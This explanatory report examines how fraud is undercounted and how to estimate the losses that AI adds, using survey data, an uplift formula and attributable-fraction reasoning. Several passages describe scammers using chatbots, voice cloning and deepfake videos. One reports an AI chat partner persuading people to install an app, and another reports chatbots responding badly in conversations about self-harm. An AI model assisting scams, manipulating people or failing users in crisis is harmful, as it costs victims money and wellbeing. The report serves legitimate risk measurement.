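# Measuring how much AI adds to fraud and other misuse when most victims never report

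## How fraud is counted and why most of it is missed

Fraud means deceiving someone to obtain money or property. A scam is a fraud in which the victim believes a false story and either makes the payment or hands over the details that let someone else make it. People ran scams by letter and telephone long before generative AI, meaning software that produces text, images, speech or video on request, gave scammers new tools. Governments, banks and AI companies want to know how much harm those tools add. To find out, they first need a count of the fraud itself, and the existing counts are poor.

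The United States publishes two large national totals. The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) collects complaints online, and its *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) lists 1,008,597 complaints and $20.9 billion in losses for the year. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) keeps a database named Consumer Sentinel, which recorded 3 million fraud reports and $15.9 billion in reported losses for 2025, according to a law firm's summary of the agency's testimony, Orrick's *FTC testifies before Congress on fraud prevention and consumer protection* (2026). Both totals include only what victims chose to report. In The Spokesman-Review's *Americans lost a record $15.9 billion to scams in 2025, FTC says*, an FTC official described reported losses as just a fraction of the actual ones.

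### From a loss to a statistic

Fortune's *'What a fool I was'* (2026), an investigation by the Associated Press and the documentary programme FRONTLINE, describes a widower identified only as Simon, who met "Emily" online while grieving for his wife. Emily was an invented persona, and he lost $800,000 to the scam over the next few months. Cases like his drop out at every step between the loss and a national table. The victim has to notice the loss, think of it as a scam, tell someone, and reach an office that keeps national records, and an analyst there has to file it under the right heading.

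Victims can take a long time to notice a fraud, and some, such as a person who gives $50 to a fake charity, may never find out. In cryptocurrency investment fraud, the type with the largest losses in the FBI's figures, scammers show victims invented profits on a fake trading platform, and victims discover the problem only when they try to withdraw money. The FBI runs a programme, Operation Level Up, that traces such victims and warns them. It reached 3,780 people in 2025, and 78% of them did not know they were being scammed. That percentage probably does not hold for victims in general, since these were people whom agents had found and thought worth warning. But it means that nearly 3,000 people who were losing money would have answered "no" if a pollster had asked whether a scammer had deceived them.

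Victims who notice a loss may not think of it as a scam. A buyer who receives shoddy goods from an unknown website might blame a bad shop, though IC3's definition of non-delivery fraud covers goods of lesser quality. Federal agencies have no common definition of a scam either, according to *Consumer Protection* (Bagdoyan, 2026), testimony to Congress on behalf of its audit agency, the Government Accountability Office (GAO). The FTC has used "scam" and "fraud" interchangeably for decades. Gallup's *United States of Scams* (2026), a survey of US adults, used a narrower definition that excluded identity theft and fraudulent card charges unless someone had personally tricked the victim.

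Gallup also asked whom the victims had told. The answers cover scams from 2025 that hit the respondent or someone else in the household.

| Whom the victim told | Share of scams |
|---|---|
| At least one institution | 79% |
| Bank or other financial institution | 55% |
| Payment app | 25% |
| State or local police | 18% |
| FTC | 10% |
| Federal law enforcement | 7% |
| FTC or federal law enforcement | 13% |

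Most victims do tell someone, usually a bank. The reporting rate, meaning the share of cases that reaches a given record, falls from 79% for any institution to 13% for the federal bodies behind the national totals. In another national survey, which Bera (2026) presented for the Aspen Institute in *A Pervasive Threat*, three in four victims had told their financial institution, nearly ten times as many as had told law enforcement. Gallup found that only about three times as many told a bank as told local police. Much of the difference may arise because Bera's survey asked about fraud and scams together, and someone who finds a strange charge on a card has good reason to call the bank but little reason to call the police. Older estimates that Bagdoyan cited are also low: 15% of fraud victims reported to law enforcement (Justice Department, 2015), and about 5% of mass-market fraud victims complained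 to a government agency or the Better Business Bureau, a non-profit that takes complaints about businesses.

Victims are more likely to report larger losses, so reported scams are not representative of all scams. In Gallup's data, victims reported to federal authorities 3% of scams that took less than $125, 11% of those that took between $125 and $1,999, and 20% of those that took $2,000 or more. This is one reason the average loss was $20,699 per complaint to IC3 but $5,578 per scam in Gallup's data, where the median was only $500.

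Finally, complaints can be misclassified. IC3's form has no field for the type of scam, so analysts read the victim's account and assign one. Officials told GAO that IC3 used to let people choose the type, but they mostly chose the wrong one. Each complaint now gets only one crime type, so a romance that leads to a fake trading platform is counted under either "Confidence/Romance" or "Investment", though it could reasonably go under both. IC3 separately labels complaints that mention AI (22,364 in 2025).

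### What each record contains

The $20.9 billion in losses reported to IC3 covers all internet crime, including ransomware and data breaches as well as scams. The FBI classes about $17.7 billion of it as cyber-enabled fraud. Some people file more than once, and the FBI removes duplicate losses as far as it can.

Consumer Sentinel pools complaints from nearly 180 data sources, but three of them, the FTC itself, the Better Business Bureau and the FBI, supplied over three quarters of its fraud complaints in 2024. The sources collect different information. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's form has no box for the amount lost, so its complaints add nothing to Sentinel's dollar total. The FBI told GAO that it does not pass on complaints filed on behalf of a named business or referred to a field office. This helps explain why the FBI's IC3 shows a larger loss than Sentinel, even though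 it contributes complaints to Sentinel. Business email compromise, in which criminals trick a company into wiring money to them, accounted for $3.0 billion of IC3's figures. Because the two records overlap by an unknown amount, adding their totals would count some losses twice.

The pool also changes from year to year. The FTC's *Consumer Sentinel Network News* (2026) reports that 70 data sources were added during 2025. Reported losses rose by 25% that year, and some of the rise may come from the added sources. However, the FTC also saw many more people report losses above $100,000, which new sources alone would not obviously explain.

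Police records include only the cases that victims reported and officers wrote down. More than 20 states contribute data to Sentinel, according to the FTC, but much of what local police hear stays in local files. Simon did go to the police, who told him, "You have to kiss that money goodbye."

Banks and payment apps hear about far more scams than any public body does, but their records are private. The suspicious activity reports that banks file with the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network are meant to flag payments they distrust. ASIS International's *How Widespread are Scams?* repeats a Treasury estimate, from 2021 data, of $200 billion in suspicious activity related to impersonation. That is not the amount lost, because a suspicious payment may turn out to be innocent or may never go through.

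In a victimization survey, researchers ask a random sample of people whether they have been defrauded. This is the only one of these sources designed to include victims who told nobody, and it gives much larger totals (Gallup's estimate for 2025 is $68 billion). It still depends on people noticing the scam, remembering it and being willing to admit it.

AI incident databases also collect individual cases, largely from news coverage. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) observes that most evidence on harm from AI-made fake content comes from these databases, such as the AI Incident Database and an OECD monitor, rather than from studies of whole populations. The cases are useful for learning what scammers do but are a bad guide to how often they do it. A reporter will write about the executive who wired millions to a fake colleague but will probably never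 hear about the pensioner who lost $400. A rising count may also reflect either more crime or more interest in AI among editors.

Criminologists call crime that appears in no official record the dark figure. For scams, its size depends on which record is used, since a case reported only to a bank is missing from the FTC's total. Surveys can find many of the victims who know what happened but did not report it, but neither surveys nor complaint forms can find those who have not noticed the scam. GAO has asked the agencies to produce a single national estimate that accounts for unreported scams. According to Bagdoyan, the FBI answered that diverting law enforcement resources to this work would not be a wise use of public money, and that an agency with a statistical or consumer protection mandate, such as the FTC, was better placed to lead it. The FTC pointed to its existing estimates of consumer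 fraud in general.

### Why victims stay silent

Gallup asked respondents which of several reasons applied when a victim had not reported a scam. In 75% of these cases the victim did not think a report would bring the money back, in 64% the victim did not think it would help stop future scams, and in 58% the victim was unsure where to report. These percentages come from roughly a hundred cases, so the gap between 64% and 58% could easily be due to chance. Victims had some reason to doubt they would get their money back. The victim recovered nothing in two thirds of the scams in the survey, and among victims who reported, 53% were dissatisfied with the outcome and 30% were satisfied.

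Sixty-five percent of all adults told Gallup that they would not know where to report a $5,000 scam. At least eight federal agencies take complaints. Looking for the right one is risky because scammers also pose as the authorities. In 2025, the FBI issued public warnings about people impersonating IC3 and copying its website. After Simon reported his loss, another scammer offered to connect him with the Secret Service for a fee.

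Interviews bring out shame better than a list of survey options does. Simon has not told most of his family. The reporters spoke to 58 people who had lost money to online scams, and many described ridicule from friends and relatives or police who brushed them off. These people were willing to talk to a journalist, so the most ashamed are presumably missing. In Bera, 14% of those who reported to a financial institution or company said it had made them feel to blame. The figure was 28.7% among Black respondents and 9.7% among white ones. If people who expect blame report less often, complaint data will misrepresent who the victims are as well as how many there are.

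Some victims also fear prosecution. A woman Gallup interviewed had taken a "secret shopper" job that turned out to be a scam, and she worried that the police would charge her for her part in it. Her fear had some basis, because fake employers and fake lovers do use their victims to move stolen money. Companies keep quiet too. Bengio and colleagues list embarrassment and fear of further harm among the reasons institutions and individuals hesitate to report fraud involving AI.

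### Where AI comes in

Scammers use language models to write official-looking emails and the patient, affectionate messages of romance scams, and to write fluently in languages they don't speak. The FBI describes investment scammers generating thousands of conversations, each of which looks different to the person receiving it. Scammers also clone voices to imitate particular people, such as a grandchild in trouble or a chief executive ordering a transfer. Fake videos show celebrities giving endorsements they never gave, and fake job applicants have used altered voices in online interviews. KTVU's *FBI report adds AI-enabled scams for the first time* (2026) also lists forged identification documents. Victims may well notice an odd video, but a well-written message gives them little sign that AI wrote it.

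Measuring how much AI adds to fraud requires separating three quantities. Total fraud is everything scammers take, reported or not, and the main obstacle to measuring it is the dark figure, the part that goes unreported. The AI-involved share is the part of that total lost in scams where the scammer used AI at some point, whether or not it made any difference. The AI-caused part is the money that victims would still have if AI had not been available. If a scammer uses a chatbot to tidy the grammar of an email that would have fooled its reader anyway, the loss belongs to the AI-involved share but not to the AI-caused part.

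Fuller reporting would greatly improve estimates of total fraud. It would improve estimates of the share involving AI only as far as victims or investigators can recognise AI. Estimating how much fraud AI causes requires different evidence, because victims cannot know whether a scam would have happened, or worked, without AI.

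## What uplift means: losses that involve AI and losses that AI caused

Uplift is the harm that occurs with AI available minus the harm that would have occurred without it. For fraud, uplift measured in money is the loss that AI caused. Researchers have to infer the second amount, which is a counterfactual.

Researchers and AI companies use "uplift" in other senses. According to *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), the research institute RAND applies the word to any increase in human performance from access to AI, and the UK AI Safety Institute uses it in studying how bad actors could use AI for harmful tasks. OpenAI rarely uses the term, and has used it to mean the improvement of one model version over another. These senses mostly concern ability, and scammers can become more able without anyone losing more money. The word also suggests an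 increase, but the subtraction gives a negative number if AI prevents more fraud than it adds.

### Involvement, capability and saved labour

AI can be involved in nearly every scam an organisation runs and still cause little of the loss. In *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) interviewed 145 insiders of romance-baiting operations, in which scammers build a relationship over weeks and then steer the victim to a fake investment platform. Most of the insiders were trafficking survivors whom gangs had forced to work in compounds. The researchers began asking about AI in late 2024, and all 34 people they interviewed from then on reported using ChatGPT daily. Workers used it to polish their tone, translate messages and draft replies from the chat history. If those accounts are typical, the share of scams at such compounds that involve AI is close to 100%.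 But the business was already very profitable on human labour, and we cannot tell from the interviews how much less money it would take without ChatGPT.

Test results are even further from an estimate of harm. A benchmark scores a model's answers on a fixed set of tasks and involves no victims or offenders. A randomised trial comes closer because it measures what changes when some people are given AI and others are not, but the people, the task and the model may still differ from those in real fraud. In an experiment by Gressel and colleagues, 46% of participants installed a harmless app when an AI chat partner asked them to, compared with 18% when the partner was human. To estimate dollar losses from this result, one would need to know how many gangs run such a system and whether people who install an app would also hand over their savings.

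A criminal can also save labour without doing victims any more harm. In one division of about 300 people in Myanmar, 87% of the staff handled first contact and trust-building, which is mostly scripted text chat. Suppose the gang replaced all of them with a language model that sent the same messages to the same people with the same results. The gang's costs would fall, the victims would lose exactly what they lose now, and uplift would be zero. (Insiders said that gangs had not gone this far, mainly because trafficked labour was still cheaper than paying for access to a model.)

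The saving affects victims once it changes what the gang does. Weeks of conversation are expensive, so operators drop people early if they have little money or keep expressing doubts. If a conversation cost almost nothing, many of those people would be worth pursuing, and losses would rise. If the gang needed fewer trafficked workers, that would reduce a different harm, which a measure in stolen dollars leaves out.

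### The formula

Let T be total fraud losses in a year and s the share of those losses that involves AI. The AI-involved loss is then s × T. Let R be the factor by which AI multiplied the take of those scams. Without AI, they would have taken s × T ÷ R. Subtracting this from what they did take gives:

AI-caused loss = s × T × (1 − 1/R)

If T is $68 billion and s is 12%, the AI-involved loss is $8.16 billion. If R is 1.5, those scams would have taken $5.44 billion without AI, and AI caused the remaining $2.72 billion.

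| R | AI-caused loss | Share of all losses |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | −$2.0 billion | −3% |
| 1 | $0 | 0% |
| 1.5 | $2.7 billion | 4% |
| 4.5 | $6.3 billion | 9% |
| Extremely large | $8.2 billion | 12% |

These inputs are illustrative. The $68 billion is Gallup's survey estimate for 2025, the 12% depends on people being able to tell that a scammer used AI, and measured values of R come from a few narrow settings. The AI-caused loss can't exceed the AI-involved loss, and approaches it only if the scams would have taken almost nothing without AI. Changes in R matter most when R is small. Raising it from 1 to 1.5 adds $2.7 billion to the AI-caused loss, while doubling it from 4.5 to 9 adds only $0.9 billion. An error in s or T changes the AI-caused loss by the same proportion, so if the true total is twice as large, the AI-caused loss is too.

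Epidemiologists use the same calculation to estimate how much disease a risk factor causes. *Bias assessment and correction for Levin's population attributable fraction* (Ferguson, Alvarez and colleagues, 2024) discusses Olli Miettinen's version, which multiplies the share of patients who have the risk factor by (RR − 1)/RR, where RR is how many times higher the risk factor makes their risk. In the paper's invented example, 15% of a population has a disease, 60% of the patients have high blood pressure, and high blood pressure multiplies the risk by 1.5. High blood pressure therefore causes 0.6 × 1/3, or 20%, of the cases, and without it 12% of the population would have the disease instead of 15%.

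In the example, people with high blood pressure also exercise less, which raises their risk too. Simply comparing people with and without high blood pressure would give a ratio of 1.83 and wrongly attribute 27% of the disease to high blood pressure. The same error could occur with scams. If large, well-trained gangs adopt AI first, AI scams will take more money than other scams even if AI contributes nothing. R therefore has to compare what AI scams took with what the same offenders would have taken without AI.

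R also has to be a ratio of totals. Suppose two gangs each take $10 million with AI. Without it, one would have taken the same amount and the other would have taken $2.5 million. Their ratios are 1 and 4, which average 2.5. But together they took $20 million where they would have taken $12.5 million, so R is 1.6. Using the average would put the AI-caused loss at $12 million, when it is $7.5 million.

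Finally, s and R must refer to the same kind of AI use. Levine (2006), in *What Does the Population Attributable Fraction Mean?*, points out that a risk factor defined broadly enough can account for almost anything. If being over 15 counts as a risk factor for breast cancer, it accounts for 100% of cases. Similarly, if AI involvement includes any use of a translation tool or grammar checker, s might approach 100%, but the average benefit per scam would be small and R would be close to 1. Multiplying that broad s by an R from an experiment with a fully automated scam agent would greatly overstate the AI-caused loss.

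### What R is made of

AI could increase scam losses by drawing in more offenders, letting each one make more attempts, making attempts more convincing or getting more money out of each victim. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) uses the same four factors to model nine kinds of cyberattack. Yearly harm is the number of offenders, times the attempts each makes per year, times the chance that an attempt succeeds, times the loss per success. One model covers attacks on small and medium-sized firms with ransomware, software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. In the version without AI, ten groups each make 200 attacks a year, 6.4% of the attacks succeed, and each success costs the victim about $0.8 million, for a total of about $102 million a year.

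R is therefore four ratios multiplied together, each comparing a factor with AI to the same factor without it. Murray and colleagues combine the two that concern quantity and call the result volume uplift:

Volume uplift = (attempts per offender × offenders, with AI) ÷ (attempts per offender × offenders, without AI)

They call the ratio of success rates efficacy uplift. They also discuss target uplift, the ability to attack larger and better-defended victims, but found no simple equation for it. In fraud, target uplift would show up partly as a larger loss per success.

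Because the four factors multiply, small changes compound. If AI raised each factor by 20%, losses would roughly double. Changes can also partly offset each other. For example, three times as many attempts at half the success rate gives an R of 1.5. An experiment that finds AI-written messages more persuasive therefore measures only one of the four ratios, and R could be higher or lower than that ratio.

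Murray and colleagues modelled their AI-assisted values rather than observing them. For the ransomware model, nine cybersecurity experts estimated the effect of AI from descriptions of the hardest hacking tasks an AI system could complete. For the other eight models, the researchers prompted a language model to answer as five different experts. They tried both methods only on ransomware, and the results differed widely. In some cases the human experts expected an increase more than ten times as large as the simulated experts did. The simulated experts' range was also very wide, from about $9 million to $1.7 billion in yearly harm from this kind of ransomware with the AI of late 2025. Murray and colleagues call their results illustrative and advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers.

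The models also compare a world in which every attacker makes full use of AI with one in which none really benefits from it. This comparison sets s in the formula to 100%, so the models would overstate the harm AI adds while only some attackers use it. With those reservations, the largest overall increase from 2025's AI came in the model of an amateur criminal who sends deceptive emails to redirect a company's payments, which is also the model closest to ordinary fraud. No single factor drove the increases across all nine models.

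### Hard cases

The formula compares what AI scams took with what they would have taken without AI. It treats all other fraud losses, 88% of the total in the example above, as if they would have been the same without AI. This simplification is reasonable in some cases and badly wrong in others.

It also doesn't specify what a world without AI is. Levine argues that an estimate of preventable harm means little unless someone can name an intervention that would prevent it. Her example is obesity, which diet, gene therapy and liposuction could all reduce, with different effects on how many people die. Similarly, if one AI company blocked every scammer, most could switch to another company's model or run one on their own computers, and losses might hardly change. If nobody had AI, scammers would lose their writing tool, but banks would also lose any fraud detection they had built with it. This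 report defines uplift by comparison with a world where nobody has AI. A company deciding whether to restrict its own model needs a different and probably much smaller number.

**A chatbot replaces a hired writer.** A scammer used to pay a freelancer for fluent emails and now gets them from a chatbot. If the new emails are equally convincing and he sends the same number, R is 1 and the uplift is zero. Levine describes a distinction that Sander Greenland and James Robins drew between excess cases, which are those beyond the number that would have occurred anyway, and cases in which a factor played some part in causing the disease. Every victim here read and believed something AI wrote, so AI played a part in all of these losses, but it caused no excess losses, and uplift counts only those.

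The amounts that different causes add to fraud losses do not sum to the total. Suppose a scam needs an AI-made video, an advertisement on a social network and a cryptocurrency payment. Removing any one of them would prevent the whole loss, so each can be responsible for 100% of it. So if AI is estimated to have caused 4% of fraud losses, other causes could still be responsible for more than 96%.

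**A gang moves into AI fraud.** Suppose a gang takes $10 million a year from fake charity appeals. It then switches to investment scams that use celebrity videos it could not have made without AI, and takes $14 million a year. The uplift is $4 million a year, because the gang would have stolen the other $10 million anyway. An analyst who looked only at the celebrity scams would miss this and attribute all $14 million to AI. The gang's switch is an example of displacement, in which one kind of fraud grows partly at the expense of another.

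The formula can handle this case if R is measured for the offenders rather than for the type of scam. The gang took $14 million instead of $10 million, so R is 1.4, and $14 million × (1 − 1/1.4) is $4 million. Displacement between victims or between gangs is harder to handle. A retiree who loses all her savings to an AI scam has nothing left for the next scammer to take, so some of the AI-involved loss replaces losses to other people's scams. An analyst would have to look at total fraud to see this. A rival gang can also take over the charity appeals that the first gang abandoned, which has the opposite effect.

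**AI translation can shift losses between countries.** Interviewees told Gressel and colleagues that ChatGPT let them target people in Arabic, Cantonese, Spanish, Portuguese, French and Italian. Suppose an operation takes $10 million a year from English speakers. With AI translation, its workers spend some of their time on Portuguese speakers instead, and the operation takes $7 million from English speakers and $6 million from Portuguese speakers. Uplift is $3 million worldwide, made up of $6 million in Portuguese-speaking countries and minus $3 million in English-speaking ones. A national survey would correctly measure uplift in its own country but would be misleading as an estimate of worldwide uplift.

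If there was no fraud before, R is undefined because it would divide by zero. The subtraction still works, and the whole loss in the new country counts as uplift. But an analyst should first check that the starting point really was zero. A gang that traffics workers from many countries, for example, could presumably have found Portuguese speakers to run the fraud without AI.

**Banks use AI too.** Suppose scammers' use of AI adds $2.7 billion in losses, while AI lets banks block $3.5 billion in scam payments that their older systems would have missed. Uplift is then minus $0.8 billion, even though AI made scammers more dangerous. The formula gives only the $2.7 billion that scammers' use of AI adds, given banks' existing defences. Murray and colleagues also leave defenders' use of AI out of their models, arguing that attackers probably adopt it faster. That may be true at first, but the assumption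 becomes weaker over time. An AI company deciding how hard to fight misuse of its chatbot would want the $2.7 billion figure, because banks would keep their filters even if the company blocked scammers.

### Exposure and harm per exposure

Analysts rarely have a world without AI to compare with, so they often look at whether recorded AI harms are rising. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, explain why raw counts are a poor guide. A count can rise because people report more of what happens to them, because there are more opportunities for harm, or because each opportunity does more harm. They call the opportunities exposure. For scams, the best measure of exposure would be the number of attempts that reach people, including those that fail. The relationship is a simple product:

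Recorded harm = reporting rate × exposure × harm per exposure

The method starts with a question that specifies who is at risk, what exposes them, which harm to count and over what period. One such question is how many US residents exposed to investment scams with AI-made video, images or voices lose money in a calendar year. The analyst then estimates harm and exposure for two periods, using direct records if they exist and indirect measures or expert judgement if they don't. If the plausible range spans more than a factor of 100, the analyst gives no estimate. The trends in harm and exposure determine which of four categories the question falls into, and multiplying them gives the last column of the table.

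| Category | Exposure | Harm per exposure | Total harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Escalating | Rising | Rising | Rises |
| Mitigating | Rising | Falling | Can rise or fall |
| Concentrating | Falling | Rising | Can rise or fall |
| Receding | Falling | Falling | Falls |

If the data cannot settle either trend, the question is Unclassifiable.

The label "Mitigating" can apply even when the number of harmful cases is growing. Mengesha and colleagues applied the method to conversations in which US users told a chatbot about suicidal thoughts or self-harm. They combined OpenAI's figures on how often such conversations occur and how often its models respond badly with estimates of total chatbot use. The estimated number of these conversations rose from about 4 million in 2024 to 12 million in 2025. The number in which the chatbot encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it rose by two thirds, from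 about 2.4 million to 4 million, but the share of conversations that went badly fell from 60% to about 33%. The estimates rest on strong assumptions, such as that other companies' chatbots behave like OpenAI's. After allowing for the uncertainty, the method gave "Mitigating" a weight of only 59%.

The same thing could easily happen with scams. If AI makes attempts almost free, scammers have less reason to choose their targets carefully, and many of the extra messages will reach people who are unlikely to fall for them. Losses per attempt would fall, but if attempts tripled and the loss per attempt halved, total losses would still rise by 50%. A bank that saw a smaller share of attempts succeed might conclude that the danger was shrinking while its customers were losing more money.

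Mengesha and colleagues could not classify scams that use AI-made media. Investment-fraud complaints to the FBI rose by about half between 2024 and 2025, and the researchers thought AI use and exposure had probably risen too. They found no reliable count of attempts, because scammers do not disclose them and people seldom report scams that failed. They suspected that exposure was growing faster than harm, which would make the category "Mitigating", but the evidence was too weak for more than a guess.

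Comparing two periods can show how much the number of victims has grown, even when many victims stay silent. If 5% of victims report in both years, reports rise in proportion to victims, and the analyst does not need to know the rate. The comparison fails if reporting changes. News coverage of voice cloning, or a new question about AI on a complaint form, could lead more victims to mention AI even if scammers do nothing differently.

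A rise from one year to the next is also different from uplift. Scammers had AI in both 2024 and 2025, so comparing those years shows how the harm is changing but leaves out whatever AI had already added by 2024. The comparison also doesn't account for displacement. Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge this in their example of driverless cars, where recorded crashes nearly doubled while crashes per mile fell by about 40%. They say a full analysis would subtract the crashes human drivers would have had on the same journeys. For fraud, this would mean subtracting the money the same offenders would have stolen by other means.

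## What victimization surveys can and cannot measure

The formula for AI-caused loss requires a figure for total fraud losses, including those that victims never reported. Victimization surveys are the usual source, but their estimates vary widely. Two US government surveys of 2017 put the number of fraud victims at about 40 million and about 3 million. The difference is far too large to be chance. It comes from how researchers designed the surveys, and the same design choices affect any estimate of how much fraud involves AI.

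### How researchers find victims

Survey researchers pick people at random, so victims who told nobody are as likely to be picked as those who complained. But many of the people picked do not take part. *Mass-Market Consumer Fraud in the United States* (Anderson, 2019) reports a response rate of about 12% for the FTC's 2017 survey, which consisted of 3,717 telephone interviews.

Researchers weight the answers so that the sample matches the population in characteristics such as age, sex, race and education. This doesn't help if victims are keener to take part than other people of the same age and education. Florêncio and Herley (2016), in *Sex, Lies and Cyber-crime Surveys*, a critique by two Microsoft researchers, show that for a rare crime:

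Estimated victim rate ≈ true victim rate × (victims' response rate ÷ non-victims' response rate)

If victims are five times as likely as non-victims to respond, the survey will show about five times too many of them. Florêncio and Herley suspect this happened in a 2007 survey on phishing, in which fake messages trick people into giving away passwords or account details. The survey, by the research firm Gartner, found ten times as many victims as studies using other data did.

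The researchers must also decide which experiences count, because people disagree about what fraud is. When the FTC asked people in 2003 whether they had been victims of fraud, many who had been through something the FTC counted as fraud answered no, and many who answered yes described something else. In 2017 the FTC's interviewers did not use the word "fraud". They asked, for example, whether the respondent had paid for something that never arrived, and then whether the seller had refused to fix the problem. Follow-up questions like the second one remove honest mistakes from the count.

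People also misdate events. Someone asked about the past 12 months may include a painful loss from 14 months ago, an error called telescoping, which inflates the count. They may also forget small losses, which lowers it. A shorter period is easier to remember, but fewer respondents will have anything to report. In the National Crime Victimization Survey, the main US crime survey, interviewers speak to the same people up to seven times and ask about the previous six months. Researchers can then leave out any incident that the last interview already covered, a technique called bounding.

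The Justice Department's Bureau of Justice Statistics (BJS) added fraud questions to that survey in late 2017. The questions covered the previous 12 months, and BJS did not adjust the answers for telescoping. *Financial Fraud in the United States, 2017* (Morgan 2021) warns that some of the reported frauds may therefore have happened before that period.

Describing every scam in detail would take a long time for people who had several. BJS asked for details of the most recent incident of each type, and Gallup asked only about the household's costliest scam. The most recent incident is a reasonable sample of what happens to victims. The costliest scam is larger than average, but a total that leaves out a household's other scams will still be too low.

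Shame can keep victims from telling an interviewer what happened, just as it can keep them from telling the police. The FTC's interviewers did not ask for identifying information, and Gallup's respondents answered online or by post. The Crime Survey for England and Wales, whose results the Office for National Statistics (ONS) publishes, relies on face-to-face interviews. The ONS has people enter their own answers about domestic abuse because they may not tell an interviewer, but it asks about fraud in the ordinary interview.

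Some victims have no chance to answer. The ONS excludes people in care homes, student halls and prisons. BJS excludes homeless people and those in hospitals or prisons, and its interviewers did not ask the fraud questions when a relative answered for someone else. People with dementia, who may be especially easy to deceive, are likely to be missing for one of these reasons. The surveys also leave out losses by businesses, such as the millions a company might wire to a fraudster using a cloned voice.

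### Asking indirectly

Researchers who study embarrassing subjects sometimes use a list experiment to avoid asking for a direct admission. They split respondents at random into two groups. One group sees perhaps four harmless statements and reports only how many are true. The other group sees the same four plus "I lost money to a scammer last year". Nobody reveals which statements are true of them, but if the second group's average is 0.06 higher, about 6% of people lost money to a scammer.

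The harmless statements in a list experiment add a lot of noise. Suppose 5,173 people took part, as in Gallup's survey, and their counts had a standard deviation of one statement. The margin of error would be about 5.5 percentage points, so a result of 6% would be consistent with almost no victims or with more than one adult in ten. Matching the precision of a direct question would take about 70 times as many people. A list experiment might show that direct questions miss most victims, but it would be too imprecise to track AI scams, which are rarer.

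Another method is to ask respondents about people they know. If respondents know an average of 300 people, six of whom lost money to a scam last year, the estimated rate is 2%. Each interview then covers many people, and nobody has to admit to being a victim. But respondents can only report what they have heard, and BJS found that 23% of fraud victims had not told any family or friends. Even those who told someone probably did not tell everyone they know.

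Surveys can also ask people about victims they know, and Gallup has tried a simple version of this for scams. Forty-four percent of adults said that a relative outside their household had at some point lost money to a scammer, compared with 24% who said it had happened to them. The 44% figure can't be converted into a victim rate without knowing how many relatives each person has. For 2025, 6% of adults reported a scam against themselves and 4% reported one against someone else in their household. Part of that gap exists because some people live alone, but part may be due to secrecy at home. Gallup, the FTC and BJS all used direct questions to estimate the number of victims.

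### Gallup's estimate for 2025

Between January 8 and February 18, 2026, Gallup surveyed 5,173 adults from a standing panel that it recruits mainly by dialling random telephone numbers. The questions covered the calendar year 2025, which had just ended, so respondents probably misdated fewer incidents than if they had been asked about "the past 12 months".

The Stop Scams Alliance brought together the funders: JPMorganChase, the FINRA Investor Education Foundation, the American Bankers Association Foundation, AT&T, Checkr.org, Feedzai, Match Group, the Messaging, Malware and Mobile Anti-Abuse Working Group, Meta, Navy Federal Credit Union, Netcraft and Somos. Several have a stake in the result. Feedzai and Netcraft sell fraud protection, and governments may ask banks, phone companies and social networks to pay more towards preventing fraud. But Gallup published its main questions and its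 calculation, which makes the estimate easier to check than most.

The calculation has three inputs. In the survey, 5.8% of adults said they had personally lost money to a scam in 2025, there are 267.2 million adults in the United States, and the mean loss was $4,371:

0.058 × 267.2 million × $4,371 = about $68 billion

This mean differs from the $5,578 given earlier because it covers only respondents who were victims themselves. That earlier figure and the $500 median also cover scams against other household members.

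Gallup gives a 95% interval of $2,055 to $7,725 for the mean loss and $33 billion to $114 billion for the total. (Gallup reports 15.1 million victims, but its published inputs give 15.5 million and a range of $32 billion to $120 billion for the total. It does not explain the discrepancy, which is small compared with the other uncertainties.) Almost all of the uncertainty in the total comes from the mean loss. The 5.8% has a margin of error of about 0.8 percentage points, so the number of victims is uncertain by about 13% either way. The mean loss could be less than half the estimate or nearly twice as large.

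Gallup describes $68 billion as a minimum because it omits second scams in the same household, scams against children, and anything respondents forgot or preferred not to mention. Those omissions do lower the total, but other errors could raise it. Nobody checked the amounts, and a few exaggerated losses could outweigh many forgotten ones. The total also includes money that victims later got back. Including refunds is right for measuring what scammers take, if a bank covered them, but it overstates what victims lost in the end.

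### How a few large losses determine the total

Each of Gallup's respondents represents about 51,700 adults. One person who reports losing $100,000 therefore adds about $5.2 billion to the national estimate, before any weighting. The $68 billion estimate comes entirely from the answers of about 300 respondents who had lost money themselves.

Florêncio and Herley argue that this makes most estimates of cybercrime losses worthless. They give several examples of how much one or two answers can change an estimate. In 1983, a single wrongly recorded answer in a Federal Reserve survey added $1 trillion, or 10%, to the estimated wealth of US households. In the FTC's 2006 survey of identity theft, the researchers discarded two of nearly 5,000 responses, including one that claimed a loss of $999,999 from "theft of intellectual property". Keeping both would have added $37.3 billion and roughly tripled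 the estimate. The FTC's estimates of identity theft were $47 billion for 2004, $15.6 billion for 2006 and $54 billion for 2008. Florêncio and Herley think these changes are more likely to be noise than a sudden drop in crime followed by a rise.

They suggest dividing the mean loss by the median as a quick test of how concentrated losses are. The ratio is about 4 for US household wealth, which is so concentrated that the Federal Reserve doesn't rely on an ordinary random sample to measure it. Above that level, they say, researchers would need impractically large samples. The ratio for all the scams in Gallup's survey is about 11.

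Gallup's other figures give an idea of how concentrated the losses are. Half of the victims lost between $125 and $2,000. If this was the middle half, a log-normal curve, which statisticians often use for skewed amounts, fits well, with a median of exactly $500 and a mean of about $4,100. On that curve, the top 1% of victims, or three of Gallup's 300, suffer about 40% of all losses. Florêncio and Herley use the more extreme Pareto distribution, on which a mean of 9.7 times the median would put 78% of losses on the top 1%.

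They also argue that errors in such surveys are biased upwards. A respondent can't report a loss below zero but can exaggerate without limit, so understatements never cancel out the largest exaggerations. Invented answers matter most when the crime is rare. If 1% of people are victims and another 1% falsely say they were, half of the reported cases could be fictional.

A survey can miss rare, very large losses altogether. Suppose 5,000 Americans each lost $1 million to scams last year, or $5 billion in total. A random sample of 5,173 adults has roughly a 10% chance of including one of them. About nine in ten such surveys would miss the whole $5 billion, and the tenth would produce an estimate of about $52 billion. Even if everyone answers truthfully, most surveys of this kind will give estimates that are too low, and a few will give estimates that are much too high.

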